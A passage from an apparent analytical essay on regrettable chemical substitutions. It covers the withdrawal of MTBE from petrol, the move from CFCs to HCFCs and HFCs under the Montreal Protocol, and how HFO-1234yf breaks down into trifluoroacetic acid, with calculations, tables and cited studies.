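MTBE's benefit to air quality was small, although American cities became much cleaner in the 1990s. The EPA's panel credited reformulated petrol with substantial reductions in several pollutants, but this petrol differed from ordinary petrol in several ways, including its lower benzene content. The National Research Council concluded in 1999 that the oxygen in it had a negligible effect on ozone. Oxygen reduced emissions more in older cars, which were gradually disappearing from the roads. MTBE also helped somewhat indirectly, by making it easier to remove aromatics without losing octane.

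### The American withdrawal

In March 1999 California's governor, Gray Davis, ordered MTBE out of the state's petrol by the end of 2002. Federal law still required 2 per cent oxygen in reformulated petrol, so petrol with no oxygenates, which the state's own study had found to be the cheapest option, was illegal in much of California. The state asked the EPA to waive the requirement in April 1999, and the agency refused in June 2001. Davis postponed the ban by a year to give suppliers time to switch to ethanol. The largest were already switching when an appeals court threw out the EPA's refusal in 2003.

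The national withdrawal was just as untidy. *TIMELINE*, from the trade news service ICIS, records it year by year. In 1999 the EPA's panel called for a substantial reduction in MTBE use, and in March 2000 the head of the agency asked Congress to change the law. Congress then argued for five years, partly over whether to protect MTBE producers from lawsuits. Meanwhile, the states acted on their own, and in August 2005 New Jersey became the twenty-fifth to ban MTBE.

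The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 abolished the oxygen requirement, set a national quota for renewable fuels, and left out the legal protection that MTBE producers had wanted, but it did not ban MTBE. The EPA lifted the oxygen rule on 6 May 2006, and refiners dropped MTBE at about the same time. They no longer had a federal requirement to meet, and they risked having to pay for more contaminated wells. Petrol ran short in parts of several eastern states in April 2006 because suppliers could not get enough ethanol to the terminals.

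### Ethanol as the next substitute

This time, people looked at the replacement's effect on groundwater. The University of California recommended a full environmental assessment of any alternative to MTBE, and the EPA's panel wanted the agency to study the effects of every major new additive on air, soil and water before it went on sale.

Ethanol is clearly better than MTBE for groundwater because microbes break it down readily. They may consume it before benzene and related compounds, which would let those compounds last longer and spread further, though still not as far as MTBE. The comparison is more mixed for air quality. Ethanol makes petrol evaporate more easily unless refiners adjust the rest of the blend, and burning it produces more acetaldehyde and formaldehyde, both probable carcinogens.

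The larger objections concern farming and the climate. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës noted in 2001 that ethanol would need a lot of land, fertiliser and pesticide, and might not cut greenhouse gases much once the energy used to make it was counted. Researchers still disagree. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated that the quota expanded American corn growing by 8.7 per cent and raised national fertiliser use by 3 to 8 per cent. They concluded that the resulting ethanol was no better for the climate than petrol, and probably at least 24 per cent worse. Scully, Norris and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States*, had estimated that corn ethanol's emissions were 46 per cent lower than petrol's. Most of the gap comes from how much carbon each team attributes to newly ploughed land.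 Nobody can measure that directly, because it depends on what farmers would have done without the quota.

Only a small part of this resulted from dropping MTBE. The EPA estimated in 2000 that replacing it would mean raising ethanol production from 120,000 barrels a day to about 187,000. Congress later enlarged the quota, which now leaves room for nearly a million barrels a day of corn ethanol. If ethanol turns out to be a regrettable substitute, the main reason will be a farm and energy policy that expanded its use far beyond what was needed to replace MTBE.

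### Why Europe kept MTBE

European officials reached a different conclusion about MTBE. The European Chemicals Bureau's *European Union Risk Assessment Report* (2002), which Finnish authorities prepared, found that MTBE threatened groundwater and the taste of drinking water. It attributed the risk mainly to leaking tanks and spills from overfilling them, so the obvious remedy was better tanks. Many countries had recently tightened their rules, and officials expected the changes to take full effect by 2005.

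Europe also faced less risk from MTBE and had more reason to keep it. Its petrol contained only about 2 per cent MTBE on average, and no oxygen requirement pushed the figure up. European law was also cutting benzene and other aromatics in steps up to 2005, so refiners needed another source of octane. Denmark, which was more concerned, put MTBE on its list of undesirable substances in August 2000 and planned to use economic measures to discourage its use.

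Lowering the MTBE content of petrol helps less than one might expect. By the same arithmetic as before, water in contact with petrol containing 2 per cent MTBE would hold about 1,000 milligrams per litre, and one litre of that water could still taint 200,000 litres. The policy therefore depended heavily on tanks not leaking, and American studies had already shown that even double-walled tanks with leak detectors can leak unnoticed if badly installed.

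The available evidence suggests that Europe has avoided contamination on the American scale, at least where data are available. In *Gasoline ether oxygenate occurrence in Europe*, Stupp, Gass and colleagues (2012) found that away from local spills, MTBE and similar ethers were either absent or too dilute to taste, with concentrations generally no more than a tenth of the taste and odour thresholds. However, the report, published by the European oil companies' association, had environmental data from only 11 of 30 countries and so provides little evidence about the other 19.

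France's chemicals authority warned in its *Regulatory Management Option Analysis Conclusion Document* (2023) that MTBE's persistence and mobility could cause long-term contamination of drinking water that nobody could clean up. France planned to propose a new hazard classification for MTBE in 2024 or 2025. The resulting label would inform users but would not by itself take MTBE out of petrol. France rejected the EU's authorisation procedure, under which companies need permission to use the most worrying substances, because it does not apply to fuels.

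European refiners have partly moved to ETBE, a close relative of MTBE made with ethanol. They did so mostly because EU rules count it towards biofuel targets, not because of groundwater. ETBE is about a quarter to a third as soluble as MTBE, which is an advantage, but it is also slow to break down, and IARC now puts it in the same cancer category. As often happens, a chemical has been replaced with its nearest relative, though ETBE seems to be at least slightly better than MTBE.

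### McGarity's five decision points

McGarity identifies five decisions at which the EPA or Congress might have prevented the American contamination or made it much less severe. Some are better examples of a missed chance than others.

| Decision | What officials could have done differently | Strength of the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out lead, from 1973 | Looked at how substitutes would affect groundwater | Weak: no US refiner had proposed MTBE |
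| Waiver for MTBE, 1979 | Asked how it behaves in water | Moderate: the law required approval if catalysts were safe |
| Testing agreement, 1988 | Required tests of breakdown in groundwater and of swallowing MTBE | Strong: EPA staff had raised the issue |
| Rules for underground tanks, 1988 | Required double walls and faster replacement | Strong, though even good tanks can leak |
| Oxygen requirement, 1990 | Considered groundwater before creating the demand | Strong: MTBE had been turning up in leaks for a decade |

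(McGarity's introduction dates the lead decision to 1979, but the rules he discusses are from the early 1970s.)

In September 1988 the EPA allowed new petrol tanks to have a single wall if they were protected against rust and had some way of detecting leaks. It accepted that they would probably leak more than double-walled tanks, but judged that the extra cost of a second wall was not justified, partly because "widely available" methods could clean up spilt petrol. That assumption was reasonable for ordinary petrol but not for MTBE. The agency also gave owners ten years to upgrade old tanks and let them check for leaks partly by tracking stock, a method about which it had earlier expressed "serious reservations".

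McGarity thinks that poor communication between government offices explains Congress's decision in 1990 but not the EPA's in 1988. The EPA staff who negotiated the testing agreement knew about the leaking tanks, and the staff who wrote the tank rules knew that MTBE was in the petrol. In his view, the agency lacked the political will to confront the oil industry during a period of deregulation. The industry left it to the government to weigh cleaner air against the risk to groundwater. When a lawyer asked a senior ARCO employee whether the company had weighed the two itself, he replied that "it would have been presumptuous of us to do that".

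McGarity's explanation is persuasive for the tank rules, where stricter standards would have cost the industry a great deal. It is less persuasive for the testing agreement, because a 28-day bottle test of whether microbes break down MTBE would have been cheap, and even an agency too timid to demand double-walled tanks could have asked for one. The earliest of the three standard tests that ANSES lists dates from 1991, twelve years after the waiver and a year after Congress created the oxygen requirement.

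Better tanks alone would probably not have been enough. The EPA's panel could not show that the upgrade programme had worked, and in 2002 federal auditors found that tanks were still leaking across the country. The amount of MTBE in petrol was easier to control than the leaks.

### What there was to regret

Replacing lead was the right decision. Lead harmed children's brains wherever there was traffic, while the proven harms from MTBE are undrinkable water and the cost of cleaning or replacing it. Stupp and colleagues cite research from Taiwan in which average blood lead fell from about 20 micrograms per decilitre to 3 or less as leaded petrol disappeared. They call ethers such as MTBE a key factor in such gains. This overstates the ethers' role, because refiners had other ways to raise octane, but the fall in blood lead gives a sense of how much people benefited from removing lead from petrol.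 Even a clear link between MTBE and cancer would probably not make replacing lead a mistake.

MTBE still meets the definition of a regrettable substitution, since losing half its water is a serious harm to a city. But by the end of the 1990s, most MTBE was added to petrol to supply oxygen rather than to raise octane as lead had, so calling it a bad substitute for lead obscures what went wrong. Petrol without oxygenates could have delivered the same air-quality benefit at lower cost.

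Refiners and regulators can be blamed for allowing MTBE, which is soluble and foul-smelling, into underground tanks without first checking how long it lasts in groundwater. Many of those tanks leaked. Congress then made the problem much worse by creating demand for MTBE at several times the concentration needed for octane. Lead could have been removed from gasoline without either mistake.

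## From CFCs to HCFCs and HFCs, 1974 to 2016

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in petrol, also led the development of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about half a century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Industry later replaced some of them with HCFCs, which damage ozone much less, and with HFCs, which hardly affect ozone but warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too.

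### CFCs as a substitute

A refrigerator pumps a fluid round a closed loop. The fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet and releases it as it condenses outside. In the 1920s, most fluids that could do this were dangerous. The Open University mentions ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic, and the science writer Brian Clegg adds propane, which is flammable. Midgley wanted a fluid that was neither toxic nor flammable. He and a colleague announced the first CFC refrigerants in 1930, and CFC-12 went into production the following year.

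CFCs do not burn, and they react with almost nothing in the body. But nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they accumulate. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's first Late Lessons report, accepts that before 1974 nobody appreciated that an ozone hole was possible. It still argues that there were warning signs. CFCs were new to nature, they persisted and they spread everywhere, so any harm they did would take many years to undo.

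That was a good reason to monitor CFCs in the air, but it probably would not have persuaded a household in the 1930s to keep a refrigerator that used sulphur dioxide. CFCs are a clear case of regrettable substitution, though Midgley can hardly be blamed for it.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Air currents carry CFCs up to this layer. There, as NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* explains, they meet sunlight energetic enough to split off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

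- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone)
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂ (a loose oxygen atom sets the chlorine free)

Together these two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine is a catalyst and comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound. Bromine, from the halons in some fire extinguishers, is even more destructive. Over Antarctica, icy winter clouds convert the stable compounds back into reactive chlorine, and when the sun returns in spring, ozone disappears within weeks.

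Regulators compare gases by their ozone depletion potential (ODP), the ozone a kilogram destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, give a formula for chlorinated gases that multiplies four ratios, each relative to CFC-11:

ODP = (chlorine atoms ÷ 3) × (relative release of chlorine in the stratosphere) × (lifetime ÷ 52 years) × (137.4 ÷ molecular mass)

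HCFC-22 has one chlorine atom, a lifetime of 11.6 years and a molecular mass of 86.5. Without the release term, the formula gives 0.33 × 0.22 × 1.59, or about 0.12. The published ODP is 0.038, so HCFC-22 must release its chlorine in the stratosphere only about a third as readily as CFC-11 does.

An ODP measures all the ozone a kilogram of gas will ever destroy. It therefore slightly understates the near-term harm of short-lived gases, which do most of their damage in the first few decades, while CFC-11 spreads its damage over a century or more.

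### Adding hydrogen and removing chlorine

A molecule of CFC-12 is a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Replacing one of the chlorines with hydrogen gives HCFC-22. Hydroxyl radicals in the lower atmosphere, which are highly reactive fragments of water molecules, pull hydrogen atoms off other molecules. They can break down HCFC-22 this way but not CFC-12, which has no hydrogen, so most HCFC-22 is destroyed before it reaches the ozone layer. The lifetimes that Burkholder and colleagues list for each process that removes HCFC-22 from the atmosphere imply that only about a tenth of it breaks down in the stratosphere, whereas nearly all CFC-12 does.

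HFCs contain hydrogen and fluorine but no chlorine. The best known, HFC-134a, became the standard replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners and many refrigerators. Its ODP is zero by the formula because it has no chlorine, although HFCs have a tiny effect on ozone by changing temperatures in the stratosphere.

HCFC-22 and HFC-134a warm the climate much less per kilogram than CFC-12, but they are still strong greenhouse gases. All three contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists measure this effect as global warming potential (GWP), the warming a kilogram of gas causes over a set period, usually 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. GWP depends on how strongly the gas absorbs infrared radiation and how long it stays in the air.

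HCFC-22 causes less warming than CFC-12 mainly because it stays in the atmosphere for less time. If a gas has a lifetime of τ years, the average kilogram is present for τ × (1 − e^(−100/τ)) of the first hundred years after its release, which is about 64 years for CFC-12 and 12 for HCFC-22. While in the air, a kilogram of HCFC-22 absorbs only about 16 per cent less infrared radiation than a kilogram of CFC-12.

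The lifetimes and GWPs in this table come from the IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005). The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, wrote the report with the ozone treaty's technical panel. The ODPs for the first two gases come from Burkholder and colleagues.

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | ODP | GWP (100 years) | Warming from a 1 kg leak, as CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
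| CFC-12 | 100 | 0.75 | 10,720 | 10.7 tonnes |
| HCFC-22 | 12 | 0.038 | 1,780 | 1.8 tonnes |
| HFC-134a | 14 | 0 | 1,410 | 1.4 tonnes |

A leak of HFC-134a warms the climate about 87 per cent less than an equal leak of CFC-12. The GWPs are uncertain by about 35 per cent either way, so HCFC-22 and HFC-134a can't be ranked with confidence, but both are clearly well below CFC-12. Burkholder and colleagues give somewhat higher values for CFC-12 (12,500) and HCFC-22 (1,910).

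There are two complications. CFCs also cool the climate slightly, because ozone is itself a greenhouse gas and they destroy it. Subtracting the IPCC's central estimate of this effect brings CFC-12 down to 8,800, still six times the figure for HFC-134a. (The IPCC warns that the warming and the cooling do not simply cancel, since they occur in different places and seasons.)

The choice of period matters more. Over 20 years, Burkholder and colleagues give CFC-12 a GWP of 12,700 and HCFC-22 a GWP of 5,610, so HCFC-22's advantage shrinks from more than sixfold to a little over twofold.

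The table also leaves out HFC-23, which has a GWP of 14,310. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce a few per cent of it as a by-product. If a factory vents 30 grams of HFC-23 for every kilogram of HCFC-22 it makes, production adds the equivalent of another 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

### The warnings, 1972 to 1985

The CFC industry was the first to ask where its gases went. In 1972 the chemical company DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss the nearly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons entering the air each year, and wrote that it was "prudent that we investigate any effects". Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least 20 million dollars of research. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) give this account in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They worked on the ozone problem, so they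 are well informed but not neutral.

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs and ozone in *Nature* in 1974. At a press conference, they said a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays. Manufacturers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science. One trade magazine suggested the two men were Soviet agents.

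A year later Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. He was not writing about their replacements, but his finding gave anyone choosing another fluorinated gas a reason to check whether it also warmed the climate.

CFCs were relatively easy to replace in spray cans. The American company SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry by selling ozone-safe sprays and advertising against CFCs, and nearly all its American competitors had switched by the time the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's industry switched too. Most of Europe kept using CFCs. European companies said that no alternatives were available, although the sprays they exported to the United States were already CFC-free.

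Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners resisted longer, with somewhat better reason, because a refrigerant has to work in a sealed machine for years without poisoning anyone or catching fire. The ozone hole changed the politics. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981.

Farman's team found the ozone hole more or less by accident. A satellite programme designed to monitor the ozone layer had recorded the loss earlier, but its operators treated the readings as suspect and set them aside. Farman's team correctly blamed CFCs, though Andersen and colleagues point out that this went further than the team's evidence, because nobody had yet proved the cause.

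### The treaty and its stopgap

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It limited only CFCs and halons, and at first it required rich countries to halve their CFCs, not to give them up. Governments then tightened the treaty step by step:

| Year | Step | What it meant for the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | No limits on HCFCs or HFCs |
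| 1990 | London Amendment | Countries had to report HCFCs, which the treaty now called "transitional substances" |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Rich countries had to phase out HCFCs by 2030 |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Limits on producing HCFCs, as well as on using them |
| 2007 | Faster timetable for HCFCs | Rich countries to finish by 2020 and developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040, apart from small amounts for servicing |
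| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | First limits on HFCs under the treaty |

Negotiators accepted HCFCs knowing that they damaged ozone. HCFC-22 does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-12, and companies had been making it since 1936. HFC-134a needed new factories, toxicity tests and different lubricating oils, and commercial production began only around 1990. Waiting for it would have kept some equipment on CFCs for several more years.

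Even so, the timetable was slow for a stopgap. Developing countries have until 2030, 43 years after the Protocol was signed, to phase out HCFCs. Governments accelerated the phase-out in 2007, largely because a team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders had calculated how much the treaty was helping the climate. They were now tightening an ozone treaty mainly for climate reasons.

The same team's 2009 projections of HFC growth helped lead to the Kigali Amendment. The amendment aims to cut HFC production and use by 80 to 85 per cent by the late 2040s, according to Mongabay's *The HFC challenge* (2021). Manufacturers are now replacing some HFCs with HFOs, a newer family of fluorinated gases.

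### Hydrocarbon refrigerators

Refrigerators did not have to use a fluorinated gas. Propane and isobutane contain only carbon and hydrogen, so they cannot harm ozone through chlorine. Burkholder and colleagues list atmospheric lifetimes of 15 days for propane and 7 days for isobutane, with GWPs far below 1. The IPCC concluded that hydrocarbons used as substitutes very probably have a negligible effect on the climate.

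Öko-Recherche's *Der verzögerte Ausstieg* ("The delayed exit"), a 1991 report for Greenpeace, already had a section on CFC-free refrigerants and insulation, and another, headed "the line of convenience", on the chemical industry's substitutes. In 1992 Greenpeace commissioned a struggling East German manufacturer, later called Foron, to build prototype refrigerators that used a mixture of propane and butane as the refrigerant. The company began selling them in 1993, and the big German manufacturers soon followed, most of them using isobutane.

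The obvious objection was the risk of fire. Propane was one of the refrigerants Midgley had set out to replace, and rival manufacturers warned that the new fridges were dangerous. But a modern household fridge needs only a few tens of grams of hydrocarbon, about as much as a handful of cigarette lighters hold, and it is sealed in a welded circuit. American manufacturers had a better argument than most, because their fridges were larger and many had electric defrosting heaters that could ignite a leak. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not approve isobutane for household fridges until December 2011, well over a decade after Europeans began using it at home, and then allowed no more than 57 grams.

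Electricity use was also a reasonable worry. For example, a fridge containing 100 grams of HFC-134a might use 300 kilowatt-hours a year. If power stations emitted half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, running the fridge would cause 150 kilograms of emissions a year.

- Losing all the HFC-134a is equivalent to 141 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
- Running the fridge emits 150 kilograms every year.
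- A hydrocarbon fridge that used 10 per cent more electricity would emit an extra 15 kilograms a year, and would lose its advantage after about nine years.

Isobutane fridges turned out to be about as efficient, so this objection faded. The IPCC also expected hydrocarbons to have a small effect on local air quality, which could matter in places that already had too much smog.

The fire risk was much more serious in bigger machines. A car air conditioner holds several hundred grams of refrigerant or more, and a supermarket system can hold hundreds of kilograms, with long pipes and many joints that leak. In the early 1990s nobody had a hydrocarbon design for these machines that safety regulators would readily have accepted. The German fridges show that HFC-134a was avoidable in kitchens, but they are little evidence that it was avoidable in cars and supermarkets.

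### The case for an interim choice

HCFCs and HFCs came into use just as total emissions of CFCs and their replacements were falling steeply. The IPCC estimates that these combined emissions fell from the equivalent of about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year around 1990 to 2.5 billion around 2000. They went from being equivalent to 33 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to 10 per cent. This reduction was a side effect of protecting the ozone layer, but few climate policies have achieved one as large.

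The IPCC attributes the fall partly to the replacements' generally lower GWPs and partly to people releasing less gas overall. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had moved to HFCs by 2017. In the other 85 per cent, users had switched to a different technology, contained the gas better or given up the product. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) gives the same split but describes the 85 per cent as low-GWP alternatives.

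The warming effect of 100 kilograms of CFC-12 equals that of 1,072 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If HFC-134a replaces 15 kilograms of it and nothing fluorinated replaces the rest, the total falls to 21 tonnes, or 2 per cent of the original. On these numbers, HFCs look like a reasonable choice for the uses where non-fluorinated substitutes are hard to adopt.

Speed mattered as well, because CFCs stay in the air for so long. About 60 per cent of the CFC-12 released in any year is still there 50 years later. For HFC-134a the figure is about 3 per cent, so a mistake with HFC-134a is much easier to reverse. (Part of it does turn into TFA, an acid that persists in water. The IPCC did not expect TFA to reach levels that would seriously damage ecosystems.)

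### The case that better options were neglected

Farman wrote the chapter on halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, for the first Late Lessons report. The report's editors suggest that regulators "perhaps" tolerated the ozone damage from the second generation simply because the first had been so much worse. In their view, nobody looked properly at more benign substitutes or at different approaches. They also argue that because halocarbon makers did not pay for the damage, their products were cheaper than they should have been, which kept better technologies off the market.

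When ministers in Brussels agreed in March 1989 to phase out the listed CFCs and halons completely, Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

Containment was another neglected option. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new fluorinated gases would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, and that capturing and reusing existing gas would be cheaper and quicker. The Protocol nevertheless limits production and consumption, not leaks from old equipment. By 2002 the halocarbons in equipment, foams and stockpiles were equivalent to about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than eight years of halocarbon emissions at the 2000 rate. The IPCC found that neither the ozone treaty nor the climate treaty required anyone to keep the CFCs and HCFCs among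 them from escaping.

The experts may have been too optimistic about containment, though. The European Agency's editors say that halocarbon controls were less effective because of optimistic assumptions about sealed equipment and how well people would dismantle it. Assumptions that petrol tanks would contain MTBE were also too optimistic. Recovering more gas would have helped, but new refrigerants would still have been needed.

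The strongest criticism of HFCs is that their use grew so quickly. Their concentrations were rising by 13 to 17 per cent a year between 2001 and 2003, fast enough to double in about five years. The IPCC still expected them to account for only about 1 per cent of the warming effect of long-lived greenhouse gases in 2015. Du Toit (2024), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, notes that production and use of HFCs rose significantly because of what countries did under the treaty. According to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), the Kigali Amendment should avoid HFC emissions equivalent to 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, about as much as emissions of all CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs in 1990. Without limits, HFCs could eventually have cancelled out the climate benefit of getting rid of CFCs.

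### Whether HFCs were regrettable

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, a partnership of governments and other organisations, writes that HFCs helped fix the ozone problem but "created a new one". *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) suggests something similar in its title, although its subtitle describes a success story. The warming can fairly be called unintended, but it is doubtful that the problem was new, because CFCs were already warming the climate, and by much more per kilogram than HFCs.

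Scientists had foreseen this harm. The IPCC's first assessment gave HFC-134a a GWP of 1,200 in 1990, around the time large-scale production began. The IPCC later wrote that people noticed the warming effect of HFCs while they were still working out how to phase out the older gases. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets, listed HFCs as greenhouse gases, but it let countries choose which gases to cut and set no targets for developing countries, where demand for air conditioning was about to rise sharply.

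A regrettable substitution is supposed to involve harm that comes to light later, so HFCs fit the term badly. They were better than CFCs for both ozone and climate, and the people who chose them knew roughly what effects they would have. For cars and large cooling systems in the early 1990s, HFC-134a was probably the best gas companies could have introduced quickly. HCFCs were defensible for the same reason, at least for the first few years.

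Putting HFC-134a into new household fridges after 1993 is much harder to defend, because shops in Germany were already selling fridges without it. Governments also waited 19 years after Kyoto to set limits on HFCs as a group, although they had known from the start that HFCs cause warming. The Montreal Protocol, which they eventually used to limit HFCs, had already set an end date for HCFCs, an earlier stopgap.

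## From HFCs to HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 the European Union adopted Directive 2006/40/EC, which barred refrigerants with a GWP above 150 from the air conditioners of new cars and small vans, with full effect from 2017. HFC-134a has a GWP of about 1,400, so carmakers largely replaced it with HFO-1234yf, whose GWP is below 1. HFOs (hydrofluoroolefins) resemble HFCs but have a carbon-carbon double bond, and most break down within days or weeks. Nearly all HFO-1234yf ends up as trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which may last for centuries or millennia in water.

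### A limit on warming alone

The directive let carmakers choose the gas, and several gases met the limit. Carbon dioxide has a GWP of 1 by definition. HFC-152a, which had been on the market for decades, had an estimated GWP of about 120. HFO-1234yf became available a little later and suited carmakers best. It works at almost the same pressure as HFC-134a, so they could keep most of the existing design. Carbon dioxide needs pipes and compressors that withstand roughly ten times the pressure, and HFC-152a catches fire more easily than HFO-1234yf.

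When a rule limits one property, companies choose among the compliant products based on cost and convenience, and they have little reason to avoid a harm that no rule covers. California's smog rules similarly created a market for hexane brake cleaners.

A GWP limit also favours gases that break down quickly, since a gas that lasts only days has little time to warm the atmosphere. But the limit does not cover what the gas turns into. If the EU had also required that refrigerants not form TFA, HFO-1234yf would have failed, while carbon dioxide and HFC-152a would have passed.

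### How HFO-1234yf turns into TFA

Hydroxyl radicals in the lower atmosphere react with both HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf. To break down HFC-134a, a radical has to pull off a hydrogen atom. Few collisions do this, so the gas lasts about 14 years. HFO-1234yf has a double bond, which a radical can attach to much more easily, so it lasts only about 12 days.

HFC-134a's lifetime is therefore about 430 times as long. That difference alone would cut the GWP from 1,410 to about 3. A gas that disappears so fast also does not spread evenly through the atmosphere, which further reduces its warming.

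HFO-1234yf becomes TFA in four steps:

- A hydroxyl radical attaches to the double bond, and after a reaction with oxygen the molecule splits there.
- The larger fragment becomes trifluoroacetyl fluoride, CF₃COF.
- This dissolves in cloud droplets and reacts with water: CF₃COF + H₂O → CF₃COOH (TFA) + HF.
- Rain and direct contact with the ground remove the TFA from the air, usually within days.

The CF₃ group, a carbon atom bonded to three fluorines, stays intact through every step. HFC-134a also has a CF₃ group, but after the radical attacks, most of its molecules split between the two carbons and form no TFA. Estimates of the share that does become TFA range from 7 to 20 per cent. Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026) calculate 9 per cent in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*.

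The yield per kilogram also depends on molar mass, the mass of a fixed number of molecules. TFA's molar mass is 114 grams per mole, so one kilogram of gas produces this many kilograms of TFA: the share of molecules converted × 114 ÷ the gas's molar mass.

| | HFC-134a | HFO-1234yf |
|---|---|---|
| Molar mass (grams per mole) | 102 | 114 |
| Share of molecules that become TFA | 9% (range 7 to 20%) | About 100% |
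| TFA from 1 kg of gas | 0.10 kg (0.08 to 0.22) | 1.0 kg |

Per kilogram, HFO-1234yf produces about ten times as much TFA as the gas it replaced, or 4.5 to 13 times across the range of estimates. The figure for HFO-1234yf agrees with *Global modeling of trifluoroacetic acid surface concentration and deposition* (Khan, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), in which 10,000 tonnes of the gas yielded 9,900 tonnes of TFA in the model.

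Other HFOs form less TFA. Khan and colleagues estimate that HFO-1234ze(E), which has the same atoms as HFO-1234yf in a different arrangement, produces at most about a third as much, and perhaps only 2 per cent as much. However, sunlight can turn one of its breakdown products into HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas.

TFA belongs to the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, most of which are persistent or break down into persistent products. The OECD's 2021 definition includes almost any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon, such as a CF₃ group, so it also covers HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf. In its 2023 reporting rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a narrower definition that requires at least two fluorinated carbons and therefore excludes TFA.

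### How much TFA reaches the ground

Hart and colleagues estimated how much TFA comes from older CFC replacements and anaesthetics. They used a chemical transport model, which simulates the atmosphere as a grid of boxes and calculates how winds, chemical reactions and rain move and change the gases in each one. They included three HCFCs, six HFCs and four anaesthetic gases, and set their concentrations near the ground mainly from measurements.

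In the model, deposition of TFA from these gases rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 in 2022, plus or minus about 14 per cent. The total over those years was 335,500 tonnes. HFC-134a accounted for 28 per cent of the TFA formed in 2000 and 69 per cent in 2022, despite its low yield, because so much of it was in the air.

The team checked the results against ice cores, which preserve a record of what fell with the snow. The model matched two Canadian ice caps well, which supports the conclusion that the older gases cause most of the TFA in the Arctic. It overestimated the TFA in a Svalbard glacier, where summer melting may have washed some of it out of the ice. The model underestimated the TFA in German rain until the team added HFO-1234yf, and even then its spring and summer figures were too low.

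The totals above exclude HFO-1234yf. Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, in *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf* (preprint, August 2026), estimated how much TFA deposition comes from its use in passenger cars. They multiplied the number of cars that use the gas by the average amount in each (539 grams) and an annual leak rate of 4 per cent, then added smaller losses from filling, servicing and scrapping. They estimated that deposition from this source rose from 100 tonnes in 2014 to 3,700 in 2024. The 2024 figure could be anywhere from 1,600 to 6,400 tonnes, mostly because the leak rate is uncertain.

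Emissions in north-west Europe were 1,500 tonnes in 2023 according to the inventory, which matches an independent estimate from air measurements. Europe produced about two-thirds of global emissions from cars in 2024 because its rule came first. Canada began a similar phase-out in 2019, followed, according to the preprint, by the United States in 2021 and Japan in 2023.

HFO-1234yf is still a smaller source of TFA worldwide than HCFCs and HFCs. Including leaks from the factories that make it, it accounted for 5,100 tonnes in 2024, compared with their 22,000. That is about 19 per cent of the combined total, or 28 per cent on the highest estimate. In Europe the share could be as high as 56 per cent.

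Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *TFA generation and deposition over Europe may currently see a greater influence*, put the global share higher. They calculate that HFO-1234yf already produces 26 to 75 per cent as much TFA as HFC-134a, although emissions of HFC-134a are 22 times larger. They assumed that 12,000 tonnes of HFO-1234yf escaped in 2023, about three times the preprint's figure. To get this number, they scaled up emissions from north-west Europe by national GDP, which probably overstates emissions from countries that switched later. When the preprint's team ran its own model with 12,000 tonnes, the modelled concentrations outside Europe were well above the measured ones.

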